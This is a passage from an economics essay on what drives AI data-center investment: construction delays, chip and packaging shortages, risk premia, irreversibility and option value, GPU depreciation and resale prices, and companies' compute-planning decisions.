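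With two-year projects, the stock is still $600 billion at the end of the first year, and firms get the expanded stock a year later than they would without a delay. This costs them about $110 billion, as much as they would gain by knowing about the improvement a year ahead. They also have to finance buildings that don't yet earn anything. At a required return of 15%, paying 35% of a project's cost a year early raises its total cost by about 5%.

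Time to build differs from an adjustment cost mainly in how firms respond to very good news. If AI became ten times as valuable, firms facing adjustment costs would pay more to get chips this year. Firms facing a fixed delay would order more chips, but they couldn't get any extra this year at any price. GATE has no such delay, so the planner can use hardware as soon as it is bought, and 2025 purchases can automate work almost immediately. If chips took two years to arrive, those ordered at the start of 2025 would not be running until 2027, when output in the default simulation is already growing by 23% a year.

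### Learning and repeated good news

Apart from delays, spending may accelerate because builders get faster with practice and their suppliers add capacity. If firms in the worked example closed 10% of the gap in the first year, 20% of what remained in the second year and one-third of what remained in the third year, they would spend $240 billion, $335 billion and $429 billion in those years.

AI may also have improved in several steps. Suppose the desired stock rises from $600 billion to $1,500 billion in three equal percentage steps, one a year, and firms close a third of the gap each year. They spend $221 billion, $312 billion and $432 billion, so the yearly growth rate of spending still declines, from 48% to 38%. Once the improvements stop, spending falls to $413 billion. To match growth that rose from 51% to 69%, each improvement would have to be bigger than the last, or firms would have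 to get faster at building.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, raising the chance of another AI breakthrough from almost nothing to 50% a year increases the capital stock firms want from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, even before a breakthrough happens. They also point out that adjustment costs make firms care about prospects several years away. A firm that expects to need much more equipment in 2029 has a reason to start investing in 2026 to avoid the higher cost of rushing later.

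These explanations all fit a few years of accelerating spending, but they imply different paths afterward. If a delay caused the acceleration, spending should fall sharply once firms have paid for the backlog, from $814 billion to $375 billion in the two-year example. If good news caused it, spending should keep rising for as long as the news keeps improving. A forecaster who extends the recent trend is in effect assuming that the news will keep improving.

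### Chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and most other AI chip designers. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that the company has nearly 20 factories and packaging plants in development. The table shows the dates that TSMC gave on October 15, 2026, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), and the dates that Elon Musk gave five days later for his planned Terafab factory, as reported by Observer.

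| Factory | Status in October 2026 | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan, 3-nanometer chips | Under way | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second factory | Building finished | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, Tainan, another 3-nanometer factory | Newly approved | First half of 2028 |
| Terafab | Planned | Second half of 2028 |

The newly approved factory would begin production 15 to 20 months after the announcement, which is as short as or slightly shorter than the fastest time in VerWey's range. In Arizona, TSMC has finished the building but still needs most of a year to install and test the machines. Musk acknowledged that Terafab's schedule is quite uncertain.

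TSMC can add some capacity faster than it can build factories. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, a Taiwanese report on TSMC's earnings call, says the company is converting some equipment from 5-nanometer to 3-nanometer production. Even so, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) found that TSMC's most advanced chips were in short supply in the third quarter of 2026.

A supplier that doubts the surge in demand will last builds fewer factories, so buyers wait longer for chips. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reports that in October TSMC raised its forecast from slightly over 40% to 44% but left its capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion. TSMC also sent teams to the United States to see how quickly its customers' customers were building data centers and whether they had electricity for them. According to NOWnews, Wei found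 the results reassuring.

### Packaging and memory

An AI processor also has to go through advanced packaging, which joins it to stacks of fast memory in a single unit. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. In July, Wei described packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October he said demand still exceeded supply despite large yearly additions to capacity.

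*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, a Tom's Hardware article based on supply-chain sources whose account TSMC had not confirmed, reports that delivery times for packaging equipment have grown from between three and six months to as long as eight. TSMC is ordering at existing prices instead of bargaining for its usual discounts, apparently because it cares more about getting the machines on time. Testing also takes longer as chips become more complex. Nvidia's Blackwell chips need three to four times as much testing as the previous generation, and Rubin, the next one, may need up to seven times as much.

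Industry estimates put TSMC's packaging capacity at about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. If TSMC meets that target and the supply of processors and memory keeps up, deliveries of AI chips could roughly double in a year. If this limit doubled every year, spending could accelerate in the way the standard formula rules out.

Memory is also in short supply. In April 2026, 余 reported in *〈財報〉微軟雲端成長僅小勝、記憶體漲價影響全年資本支出 盤後震盪走低* that Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $190 billion of capital spending that year to higher memory prices. Those prices therefore raised its planned spending by about 15%.

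### Testing the formulas against prices

These price increases allow a rough test of the cost formulas. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of the 2022 stock, carried forward at 25% depreciation, implies that the five largest builders had about $900 billion of equipment at the end of 2025. They planned to spend about $755 billion in 2026. Under GATE's presets, that money would buy equipment worth only $300 billion at ordinary prices, not much more than what wears out in a year, so firms would be paying about 2.5 times the ordinary price. The multiple falls to 1.6 with an exponent of 3 and a one-year timescale, and to 1.3 with the quadratic formula and the same timescale.

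Reported price increases are closer to those given by the quadratic formula. TSMC may raise packaging prices by up to 20%, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company is considering increases of 5% to 10% for advanced wafers in 2027. Customers who want more than their allotted capacity may pay premiums that raise some costs by as much as 25%. These figures cover only part of the cost of a data center, and chip prices may already have included some of the extra cost before 2026.

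Price increases may also understate the cost of growing faster, because TSMC allocates its capacity among customers, some of whom would presumably pay more than the posted price for additional chips. But this rationing works more like a fixed delay than an adjustment cost, since a low-priority customer can't get chips this year by paying extra. A model that raises the price until demand matches supply would therefore overestimate spending on chips.

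### Buildings and electricity

Data centers need buildings, grid connections and sometimes their own gas-turbine power plants, and companies must arrange these well before the chips arrive. Their leases give some idea of how far ahead they plan. In March 2026, Microsoft had signed $197 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $93 billion nine months earlier, with some starting as late as its 2031 fiscal year. By July the total was $329 billion, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*. Meta will begin leasing large data centers in Texas in 2028 and Louisiana in 2029.

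Electricity supply may be harder to speed up than construction. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that power shortages and local opposition have delayed several AI data centers. The Chinese financial news report *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (金融界, 2026) says the rating agency Moody's expects demand for AI computing to hold up in 2027, but also expects chip shortages and limited electricity supply to make data centers slower and more expensive to build.

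### When a delay shows up in the accounts

In July 2026, Microsoft forecast capital spending of $50 billion for the third quarter and $175 billion for the year. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手*, and in October cut its forecast for the year to $170 billion. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said outside companies that rent computing power to Microsoft had delivered some of it late. She expected the missing capacity in the first half of 2027.

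The quarter's shortfall almost exactly matches the $5 billion cut for the year, which supports Hood's explanation. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48% over the same period, so weak demand is an unlikely cause. An earlier cut in the forecast, from $190 billion to $175 billion in July, came from a change in how Microsoft accounts for data center leases, and its plans stayed the same.

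Short-lived equipment, mainly processors, also rose to about 75% of Microsoft's spending in the third quarter, from 50% a year earlier. Time to build would produce this shift as companies buy chips for buildings they started earlier, though the accounting change probably also contributed by removing some leases from the total. Hood argued in July that buildings are a fairly small part of the cost and that Microsoft can change their timing, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results*. If she is right, most of a project's money is spent late, which makes spending accelerate more steeply during a building boom.

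A $5 billion delay is only about 3% of Microsoft's spending for the year, but that figure leaves out expected delays, which were already built into the company's forecast. Measuring how much shortages reduced investment would require knowing what Microsoft would have ordered if chips, buildings and power had been available immediately, and companies don't publish that.

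## Risk aversion and uncertain returns

A data center that opens on time may still earn less than its owner hoped, because nobody knows how useful AI will be by then. The chance of disappointment lowers the average return investors expect. Even when uncertainty leaves that average unchanged, investors may also demand a risk premium, an extra return for bearing risk.

In the worked example, better AI raises the desired stock of equipment from $600 billion to $1,500 billion. The answer changes if firms have to order equipment before they know whether AI will improve, and they see a 50% chance that it will. Firms that care only about the average return then build up a stock of about $1,020 billion, where the last dollar of equipment earns 40 cents a year, averaged over both outcomes. The table also shows the case where investors require five more percentage points of return for taking the risk.

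| Beliefs about AI | Desired stock at a 15% required return ($ billions) | Desired stock at a 20% required return ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| The improvement is certain | 1,500 | 1,260 |
| Even odds of the improvement or none | 1,020 | 850 |
| The improvement is certain, with even odds of another one just as large | 2,540 | 2,130 |

Even odds cut the desired stock by about $480 billion, and the risk premium cuts it by another $170 billion. In the last row, uncertainty raises investment because the only possible surprise is a good one. The breakthroughs in Wachter and Wachter's model raise investment for the same reason.

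The 15% return in the example already includes compensation for risk, since Wachter and Wachter assume a return of only 5% for the rest of the economy. An investor who both raises the required return and lowers the forecast of average earnings because AI might fail counts the same risk twice.

### One setting for two attitudes

GATE's planner is risk averse because of its utility function, the formula that converts consumption into satisfaction. The function has constant relative risk aversion, which means that people accept the same gambles, measured as percentages of their consumption, whether they consume $20,000 a year or $2 million. The parameter η sets how strongly they dislike risk. With η at 2, for example, a person would be indifferent to an even-odds bet that would either double their consumption or cut it by a third.

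The same η determines how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. The table shows both effects, using GATE's default impatience of 5% a year for the last column.

| η | Largest cut in consumption a person would risk for an even chance of doubling it | Return needed to make people save when consumption grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15% |
| 1.45 (GATE's default) | 41% | 20% |
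| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 19% | 45% |
| 6 | 13% | 65% |

The parameter η sets both how much the planner dislikes risk and how reluctant it is to give up consumption now for more later, because the formula depends only on how much a person consumes. An extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, and the formula treats being richer next year the same as being richer through luck. Real people might dislike gambles but not mind waiting for their money. A modeler who raises η to make GATE's planner more cautious about AI also makes it less willing to invest in growth that is certain.

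*GATE* bases its default value on studies of how people shift consumption between years. It also cites a review of risk aversion estimates that found an average of about 1 in economics research and substantially higher values in finance research. The finance estimates might better describe investors' aversion to risk, but using them would greatly exaggerate investors' reluctance to save.

In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a more complicated formula that separates people's attitude to risk from their attitude to waiting. Wachter and Wachter use it to vary risk aversion while keeping the attitude to waiting fixed. In their economy without AI, raising risk aversion from 1 to 6 lowers the safe interest rate from 3.9% to 3.1%, because cautious people save more in case of trouble. By contrast, if consumption grows by 2% a year, raising GATE's η from 1 to 6 increases the return that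 savers need by 10 percentage points, before any allowance for uncertainty.

### How GATE's planner learns

With GATE's uncertainty option off, the planner knows exactly how many tasks AI will automate at each level of computing power. With it on, the planner considers several possible curves relating the two. All of them start at 10% of tasks and follow the default curve at first, but they level off at different points. Users choose the number of curves, the share of tasks at which each levels off, and the probability the planner assigns to each. One curve must continue to 100%, and that curve is always the true one in the simulation.

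The planner then chooses the spending plan with the highest average welfare, weighting the result under each link by its probability. Later evidence may rule out some links, so the program computes a separate plan for each set of links that could remain.

Suppose the planner gives a 25% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks, a 25% chance that it stops at 60%, and a 50% chance that it never stops. Until AI reaches 30%, every observation fits all three possibilities, so these probabilities don't change. Once a larger training run takes AI past 30%, the planner rules out the first possibility and raises the others to 33% and 67%. Once AI passes 60%, the planner is certain of full automation.

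By default, reaching the 30% mark requires a capability of about 10^31.9 operations, more than a million times the largest training run at the start of the simulation. With extra computing power per job, a training run 316 times smaller could reach the same mark. But the updating rule printed in *GATE* compares only the sizes of training runs, so, read literally, it doesn't account for what the planner could learn from reaching the mark with a smaller run.

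In this option, full automation always turns out to be possible, so the simulation can show the planner investing cautiously and then speeding up, but not an investment boom that ends in disappointment. The option also leaves out the researchers' large uncertainty about how much computing power full automation takes.

None of the alternatives is better than the default, so turning on the option always lowers the average return as well as adding risk. Users can't easily tell how much each effect contributes. Lowering η would make the planner less averse to risk, but also more willing to postpone consumption.

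### Why most of the investment remains

Potlogea and Ho tested a case in which automation was equally likely to stop at 30% of tasks or reach 100%, with a research wedge of 10. Together, these assumptions cut initial AI investment only from 24% of gross world product to about 15%. That is still about $16.5 trillion, over 40 times the 2025 capital spending of the five largest builders of AI infrastructure.

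Much of the investment remains because even the unfavorable outcome in this test raises output enormously. With 30% of tasks automated and unlimited digital workers, GATE's economy can produce 1.5 times its starting output even if other capital stays the same. The increase is $55 trillion a year, somewhat more than the world now pays for all labor. A planner who was sure that automation would stop at 30% would still want to reach that level quickly.

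The planner also needs the same early investments whether AI can eventually do 30% of tasks or all of them, because either way it first has to get past 10%, which takes much larger training runs and many more chips. The two cases diverge only later, when the planner has to decide whether to pay for still larger runs. Larger runs are also the only way for the planner to find out how far automation can go.

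A 50% chance of full automation only halves the expected value of the part of the payoff that depends on it. By the rough calculation used earlier for the default results, getting an additional $50 trillion a year sooner justifies moving up a final training run that costs up to about $30 trillion. Halving the gain lowers that limit to about $15 trillion. If spending were proportional to the chance of success, that chance would have to be about 1.5% to explain the whole gap between the default simulation and actual spending. Few investors spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI can be that pessimistic.

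A harsher test would assume that if automation fails, it stops near 10% of tasks, where AI starts in the simulation. Larger training runs would add nothing to output in that case, so the planner would risk losing most of the money spent on them.

GATE's planner also can't go bankrupt. If AI fails, the planner has wasted some of the world's output but still runs the rest of the economy, whereas Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies building data centers could fail if profits don't grow enough. Shareholders can protect themselves from one company's failure by also owning its competitors, but they can't avoid the risk that AI as a whole disappoints, so this is the risk that should affect the premium.

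### Whether investors are rich when AI succeeds

An asset's riskiness depends on the outcomes in which it pays as well as on how much its payments vary. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), an expanded version of the paper on bond yields discussed earlier, starts from the standard rule for pricing assets. Under this rule, an investor multiplies the payment in each possible outcome by how much an extra dollar would be worth to them in that outcome, then averages the results. A payment therefore adds less to the asset's value if it arrives when the investor is already rich.

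Suppose AI is equally likely to succeed or fail. In ten years, a share will pay $150 if AI succeeds and $50 if it fails, while a safe bond will pay $100 in either case. The table compares the two for an investor with η = 2 whose consumption stays the same if AI fails.

| Investor's consumption if AI succeeds | Value of an extra dollar then, compared with if AI fails | Price of the share compared with the bond | Extra yearly return on the share |
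|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 0.25 | 70% | about 3.6 points |
| Stays the same | 1 | 100% | none |
| Falls by a quarter | 1.8 | 114% | about −1.3 points |

The usual argument for a high premium on AI assets rests on the assumption that AI makes people richer, as in the first row. Data centers then earn most in a booming economy, when their owners need the money least, which is why Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI raises the premium on shares by about three percentage points. For an investor who loses their job to AI, as in the last row, AI shares are a form of insurance and worth buying even if they return less than a safe bond.

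Andrews and Farboodi point out that outcomes in which an extra dollar would be worth nothing, such as extinction, don't affect the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date. If a data center and an ordinary factory both produce income on a given future date, a risk of extinction therefore reduces the value of that income in the same proportion for both.

### AI shares as insurance

In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen models investors who buy AI shares as insurance. Each year there is a small chance of a "negative singularity", a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter. Owners of private AI companies get the rest. Households can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet, so publicly traded AI shares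 are the best protection available. In a singularity, dividends on these shares rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%.

In Chen's model, if the chance of a singularity is 1% a year and nobody expects extinction, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares for 13.3 times. If one singularity in five causes extinction, these ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0. The gap narrows because Chen keeps the total chance of a singularity fixed, so a higher risk of extinction makes it less likely that anyone survives a singularity to collect the insurance that AI shares provide.

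Faster dividend growth explains some of the gap. Under Chen's settings without extinction, AI shares return an average of about 7.3% a year and other shares about 9.9%, so buyers accept about 2.6 points less in exchange for the insurance. If the firms in the worked example could raise money 2.6 points more cheaply, their desired stock would rise from $1,500 billion to about $1,660 billion.

Chen says that a human wrote only the preface and most of an appendix, and that AI agents wrote the rest from a human's outline and tests. According to the preface, one result, in which households block AI development that would benefit society, is wrong as written. Chen's pricing formulas do reproduce the price ratios above, but the ratios depend heavily on the assumptions. Chen assumes that risk aversion is 4, which makes an extra dollar about three times as valuable after a singularity, and that the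 households that lose from AI also set share prices.

In Caleb Maresca's model, the extra return on shares over safe assets instead rises to over 20%. With the safe rate near zero, investors would require a return of over 20% from companies, so the desired stock of computing power in the worked example would fall below $1,260 billion. If the investors who set the price of AI shares live mainly on income from capital, AI's success makes them richer, so they do not need insurance against it.

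Chen also cites the technology-heavy NASDAQ share index, which has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. This is weak evidence for the insurance theory, because prices would also rise if investors expected technology companies' profits to grow faster. Chen acknowledges that earnings growth explains part of the difference.

Bond prices are a more indirect test. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 AI model releases from November 2022 to December 2025 and found that long-term US yields fell around them. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. When yields fall, investors are paying more for a safe dollar in the future. If good news about AI makes that dollar more valuable to investors who also price AI shares, those shares pay off when money matters most to them and should carry a low risk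 premium.

But bonds and shares may have different buyers. Andrews and Farboodi mention theories in which AI enriches shareholders while the people who price safe bonds expect to become poorer, or in which wealthy households save their gains and bid up the price of safe assets. Faster growth could also lower yields by making US government debt safer, in which case the fall in yields wouldn't be evidence of who benefits from AI. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't determine which explanation is right.

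Government policy could also change the premium. Chen finds that taxing AI owners and giving the money to displaced households lowers the price of AI shares, because households need less private insurance. If voters expected such transfers, AI companies might pay more to raise money even before any tax took effect.

### Where a risk premium matters most

In the worked example, a risk premium would stop the expansion only if it raised the required return to about 49% a year, the level at which firms would prefer to stay at $600 billion. As with interest rates, a higher required return has less effect because the equipment depreciates quickly and earns most of its income early.

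Investments that pay off far in the future are much more sensitive to the required return than chips and buildings are. Raising the required return from 15% to 20% reduces the present value of income ten years away by 35%, and of income twenty years away by 57%. The same increase cuts the desired stock of chips and buildings by only 16%. A higher risk premium would therefore discourage long-term research much more than data centers that already have paying customers, even if investors thought both equally risky.

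## Irreversible spending and the value of waiting

A company can't recover the full cost of a finished data center by selling it. Economists call such spending irreversible. So far, firms in the worked example could sell surplus chips and buildings at full value if demand for AI fell. If they can't do this, a firm that might regret building has a reason to wait until it knows more, even if it doesn't mind risk. Economists call the gain from being able to wait the option value.

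### A data center that can wait a year

Suppose a site has room for $10 billion of equipment. With a required return of 15% and depreciation of 25%, the equipment has to earn $4 billion a year. It will earn $4.4 billion in the first year. After that, demand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a full site will earn $6.4 billion a year if demand is strong and $2.4 billion if it is weak. Expected earnings are still $4.4 billion a year, so the project is profitable on average.

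An investor who builds now has three quarters of the equipment left after a year. If demand is strong, that equipment is worth $12 billion (its yearly earnings divided by 40%), and spending $2.5 billion to replace the worn-out quarter adds $4 billion of value. If demand is weak, the remaining equipment is worth $4.5 billion, and the investor doesn't replace the worn-out quarter.

| Choice | Value after a year if demand is strong ($ billions) | Value after a year if demand is weak ($ billions) | Expected gain today ($ billions) |
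|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 17.9 | 8.9 | 1.65 |
| Wait, then build only if demand is strong | 6.0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Build now, with the right to resell at cost | 17.9 | 11.9 | 2.96 |

The values for building now include the first year's earnings, and the last column subtracts the $10 billion spent today. Waiting is better by almost $1 billion, because the investor gives up a year of profit but avoids owning a data center that nobody needs. In the last row, the investor can sell the surviving equipment for the $7.5 billion it would cost new, which makes building now the better choice. Building now is better at any resale price above $6.7 billion, or 89% of the cost of new equipment.

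Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, described this trade-off between the extra returns from committing early and the information gained by waiting. His "bad news principle", that only bad outcomes affect the timing of an investment, also holds in the example. If the strong case were twice as good, the expected values of building now and of waiting would each rise by about $7 billion, and waiting would stay ahead by the same amount. This is because the investor ends up with a full site in the strong case either way. A more optimistic forecast for AI therefore weakens the argument for waiting only if it also improves the weak case.

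Bernanke used the idea to explain business cycles. An event with unclear long-run consequences can temporarily make waiting more valuable, so investment falls until those consequences become clearer. An AI breakthrough could have this effect while also making equipment more productive.

### The formula in the worked example

Real investors receive news continually, not once after a year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, covers this case. Suppose the yearly earnings of a dollar of equipment vary at random, with no trend while the stock of equipment stays the same size. Their volatility, s, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change. If firms stop buying, the stock shrinks by 25% a year, and scarcity raises the earnings of each remaining dollar of equipment by (1 − a) × d, or about 17% a year.

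Firms buy whenever earnings reach some threshold, and their purchases stop earnings from rising any further. Equipment bought at the threshold can later earn less than that but never more. It still has to average 40 cents a year over its life, with early years counting most, so the threshold must be above 40 cents. To find it, solve this equation for the value of b greater than 1:

(s²/2) × b × (b − 1) + (1 − a) × d × b = r + d

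The threshold is then

required earnings = (b / (b − 1)) × (r + a × d)

The second factor, about 23 cents, is what a dollar of equipment would have to earn at first if no firm ever bought any more, since growing scarcity would offset part of its depreciation. The first factor accounts for future purchases, which will hold earnings down.

| Yearly volatility of earnings | b | Required earnings per dollar of equipment | Desired stock ($ billions) |
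|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 40 cents | 1,500 |
| 20% | 2.12 | 44 cents | 1,290 |
| 40% | 1.76 | 54 cents | 955 |

A volatility of 20% has about the same effect as raising the required return by four percentage points. At 40% volatility, firms expand their stock by $355 billion instead of $900 billion. The expansion would stop completely only at a volatility of about 68%. *Investment under Uncertainty* finds large effects, as does *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, which finds that even moderate uncertainty makes a firm's best capacity much smaller than it would be if the firm could undo its investments.

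The table assumes that uncertainty rises when AI improves. Uncertainty slows a boom only if it has increased. If volatility had been 40% all along, the original $600 billion would already reflect it, and the desired stock would still rise 2.5 times.

Rental prices suggest that a volatility of 40% is not extreme. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At 40% volatility, a typical change over five months would be about 26%, and this increase was 38%. But the rent on a single chip model probably varies more than the earnings of all AI equipment.

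### Chips, buildings and power plants

Fast depreciation limits the value of waiting because a firm with too much capital can reduce its stock by not buying more. If the desired stock falls by a third, a firm that stops buying reaches the new level in less than a year and a half at 25% annual depreciation. At 5%, the rate that Wachter and Wachter use for buildings and power supply, it takes almost eight years. The table applies the formula to both rates, keeping the required return at 15% and the capital share at one third.

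| Yearly volatility of earnings | Required earnings at 25% depreciation | Required earnings at 5% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 cents | 20 cents |
| 20% | 44 cents | 26 cents |
| 40% | 54 cents | 35 cents |

At 40% volatility, the requirement rises by 35% for the faster-wearing equipment and 76% for the buildings, so the desired stock falls by 36% and 57%, respectively. McDonald and Siegel found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, for reasonable parameter values, it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Their model of a single irreversible project fits a power plant better than a fleet of chips that needs constant renewal.

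Companies can also commit to a building first and decide on the computing equipment later. Wachter and Wachter cite estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity takes about $13 billion of buildings, power equipment and grid connections, and about $28 billion of computing equipment. A company that finishes the building and then sees demand weaken has sunk $13 billion instead of $41 billion. The empty building is an option, because its owner can install chips within months if demand is strong. But to get this flexibility, the company must first spend money on the longest-lasting part of the project.

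Uncertainty should therefore hold back new sites more than new chips for existing buildings. This could be another reason Microsoft's spending shifted toward short-lived equipment in 2026. A power plant with a grid connection is less risky than its long life suggests, because its owner can sell electricity to other customers.

### How long chips last and what they sell for

Chips physically last longer than most accounting debates imply. Zeoli notes that Google's cloud business retired Nvidia's P100 chip nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. At one university computing center, staff replaced six cards among about 1,000 over periods of up to two and a half years, a rate of less than 1% a year. The H100 figure is based on only two replacements.

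A working chip may not earn much. Amazon rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020. The chip now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Running it costs only about 40 cents an hour, so owners have no reason to switch it off.

AI chips also earn much of their income early. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in about 17 months. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) similarly concludes that new data centers typically recover their cost within a few quarters, and that owners can move older chips to less demanding work. Fast payback reduces the loss from a bad outcome, but the 2023 buyer was renting out the chip during a severe shortage. At the October 2025 low of $1.70 an hour, the same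 chip would earn about $8,000 a year and take five years to pay for itself.

Resale prices fall quickly. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, collected prices from eBay while building a computing cluster entirely from second-hand parts.

| Chip | Price when new | Used price, March 2026 | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2018) | $10,000 | $60 | 48% |
| A100 (2020) | $12,000 | $1,900 | 27% |
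| H100 (price when new is for 2024) | about $32,000 | $18,500 | about 25% |

The two newer chips have lost value at close to the worked example's 25% a year. Cao and colleagues fit a curve in which the losses speed up with age. The curve fits almost perfectly, probably because they had very few prices, and they had none for the first three years or so. They also list another used A100, apparently a different version, at $5,800, three times the price in the table.

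Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that the market for used AI chips is thin, so the price on a given day can overstate or understate their value. He also distinguishes a chip's exit value (what a buyer would pay for it) from its value in use. Specialized equipment can be worth far more to its owner than to anyone else. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 by assuming too long a useful life for their equipment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees and says better software keeps old hardware productive. Amazon's $920 million charge in late 2024 for equipment it retired early gives Burry's view some support.

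Forecasts of chip rents have a poor record. In October 2025, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported that the software company Cast AI expected prices to drop sharply in the coming quarters. By Zeoli's figures, one-year H100 contracts hit bottom that same month. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that by October 2026 rents had risen 160% since January for the H200 and 35% for the H100. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives increases of 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100. Its figures may instead show how far rents stood above a six-year straight-line decline, since they range from 9% to 143%, the same range Asianet Newsable gives for that comparison. The Russian report also says H100 rents fell by about 23%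 in the first quarter before they recovered.

An investor deciding whether to wait needs to know what equipment would sell for if demand for AI turned out to be weak, which they can't learn from prices during a shortage.

### What makes waiting expensive

A firm that waits to buy equipment loses whatever the equipment would have earned above its user cost. In the worked example, another dollar of equipment earns 74 cents a year just after AI improves and has a user cost of 40 cents, so each year of delay loses 34 cents on the dollar. Even at 40% volatility, firms would buy immediately until earnings fell to 54 cents. The option value of waiting therefore holds back only the last part of the expansion, which would lower earnings from 54 cents to 40.

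*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates a much higher cost of delay, which it calls the "speed premium". It multiplies the hours that chips sit idle before a data center opens by their hourly rental price. At the September 2026 spot price of $2.75 an hour and 70% use, a year's delay costs about $17,000 per H100. This is a fair measure for a company that already has chips and is waiting for electricity. Delay costs less for a company that hasn't bought its chips yet, because it avoids a year of depreciation and financing costs.

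Ordinary competition doesn't lower the threshold in the formula, even though rivals are the usual reason not to wait. A firm that waits may lose customers to rivals, so its option to wait is worth little. But rivals' purchases also limit what equipment can earn in good times, so every firm still needs 44 or 54 cents before buying. Moving first changes the calculation only if it brings a lasting advantage, as in the racing models discussed earlier.

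*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race between two developers to deploy AI with general human-level abilities. Waiting doesn't protect either developer from the worst outcome, because if the AI turns out to have harmful aims, both suffer the same loss, whichever of them deployed it. That loss cancels out when each compares leading with following, so the prize remains as the reason to go first.

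Some information comes only from spending. GATE's planner, for example, has to pay for larger training runs to find out how far automation can go. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies adopting AI and compares immediate deployment, waiting and a small trial. A company that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about using AI in its own business. A trial provides that knowledge and leaves the larger decision open.

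Long contracts can remove much of the uncertainty for the owner of the chips. CoreWeave (2026), which rents out AI computing power, reported $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September and expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months. If a contract fixes the rent for most of a chip's life, volatility matters little to the owner, and the threshold drops back toward 40 cents. The customer then bears the risk, and the contract protects the owner only as long as the customer can pay.

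CoreWeave's chief executive said the company could sell all its capacity immediately but was choosing to hold some back, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Rents on its older chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter, so it had reason to expect better offers later.

### How companies describe the choice

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explained his own decision about computing power on the Dwarkesh Podcast (Fortune, February 2026). Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. Because data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, he had to decide then how much computing power to have in late 2027. If growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory commit to $1 trillion a year of computing power.

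Amodei described a "hellish demand prediction problem" in which no hedge could save Anthropic from bankruptcy if revenue came to only $800 billion. Revenue would be $250 billion with fivefold growth, and $100 billion if tenfold growth arrived a year late. He therefore planned for hundreds of billions instead of trillions, accepting that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers.

Amodei's illustrative numbers show that he is cautious more because of bankruptcy than because of the average loss. In his simplified model, $50 billion of computing power for running AI supports $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar of computing power that a company lacks costs it $2 of profit, while each unneeded dollar costs it $1. A company that cared only about average profit would buy enough to have a two-in-three chance of meeting demand. It could also use any excess for research, which Amodei says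 happens when demand falls short. The calculation includes no option value, because Anthropic has to choose how much to buy before it learns what demand will be.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that buying $1 trillion of computing power a year would bring large gains if a competitor was doing the same. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. His revenue forecast soon proved too low. He later said that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 80-fold growth over a year, and that Anthropic had not planned for this.

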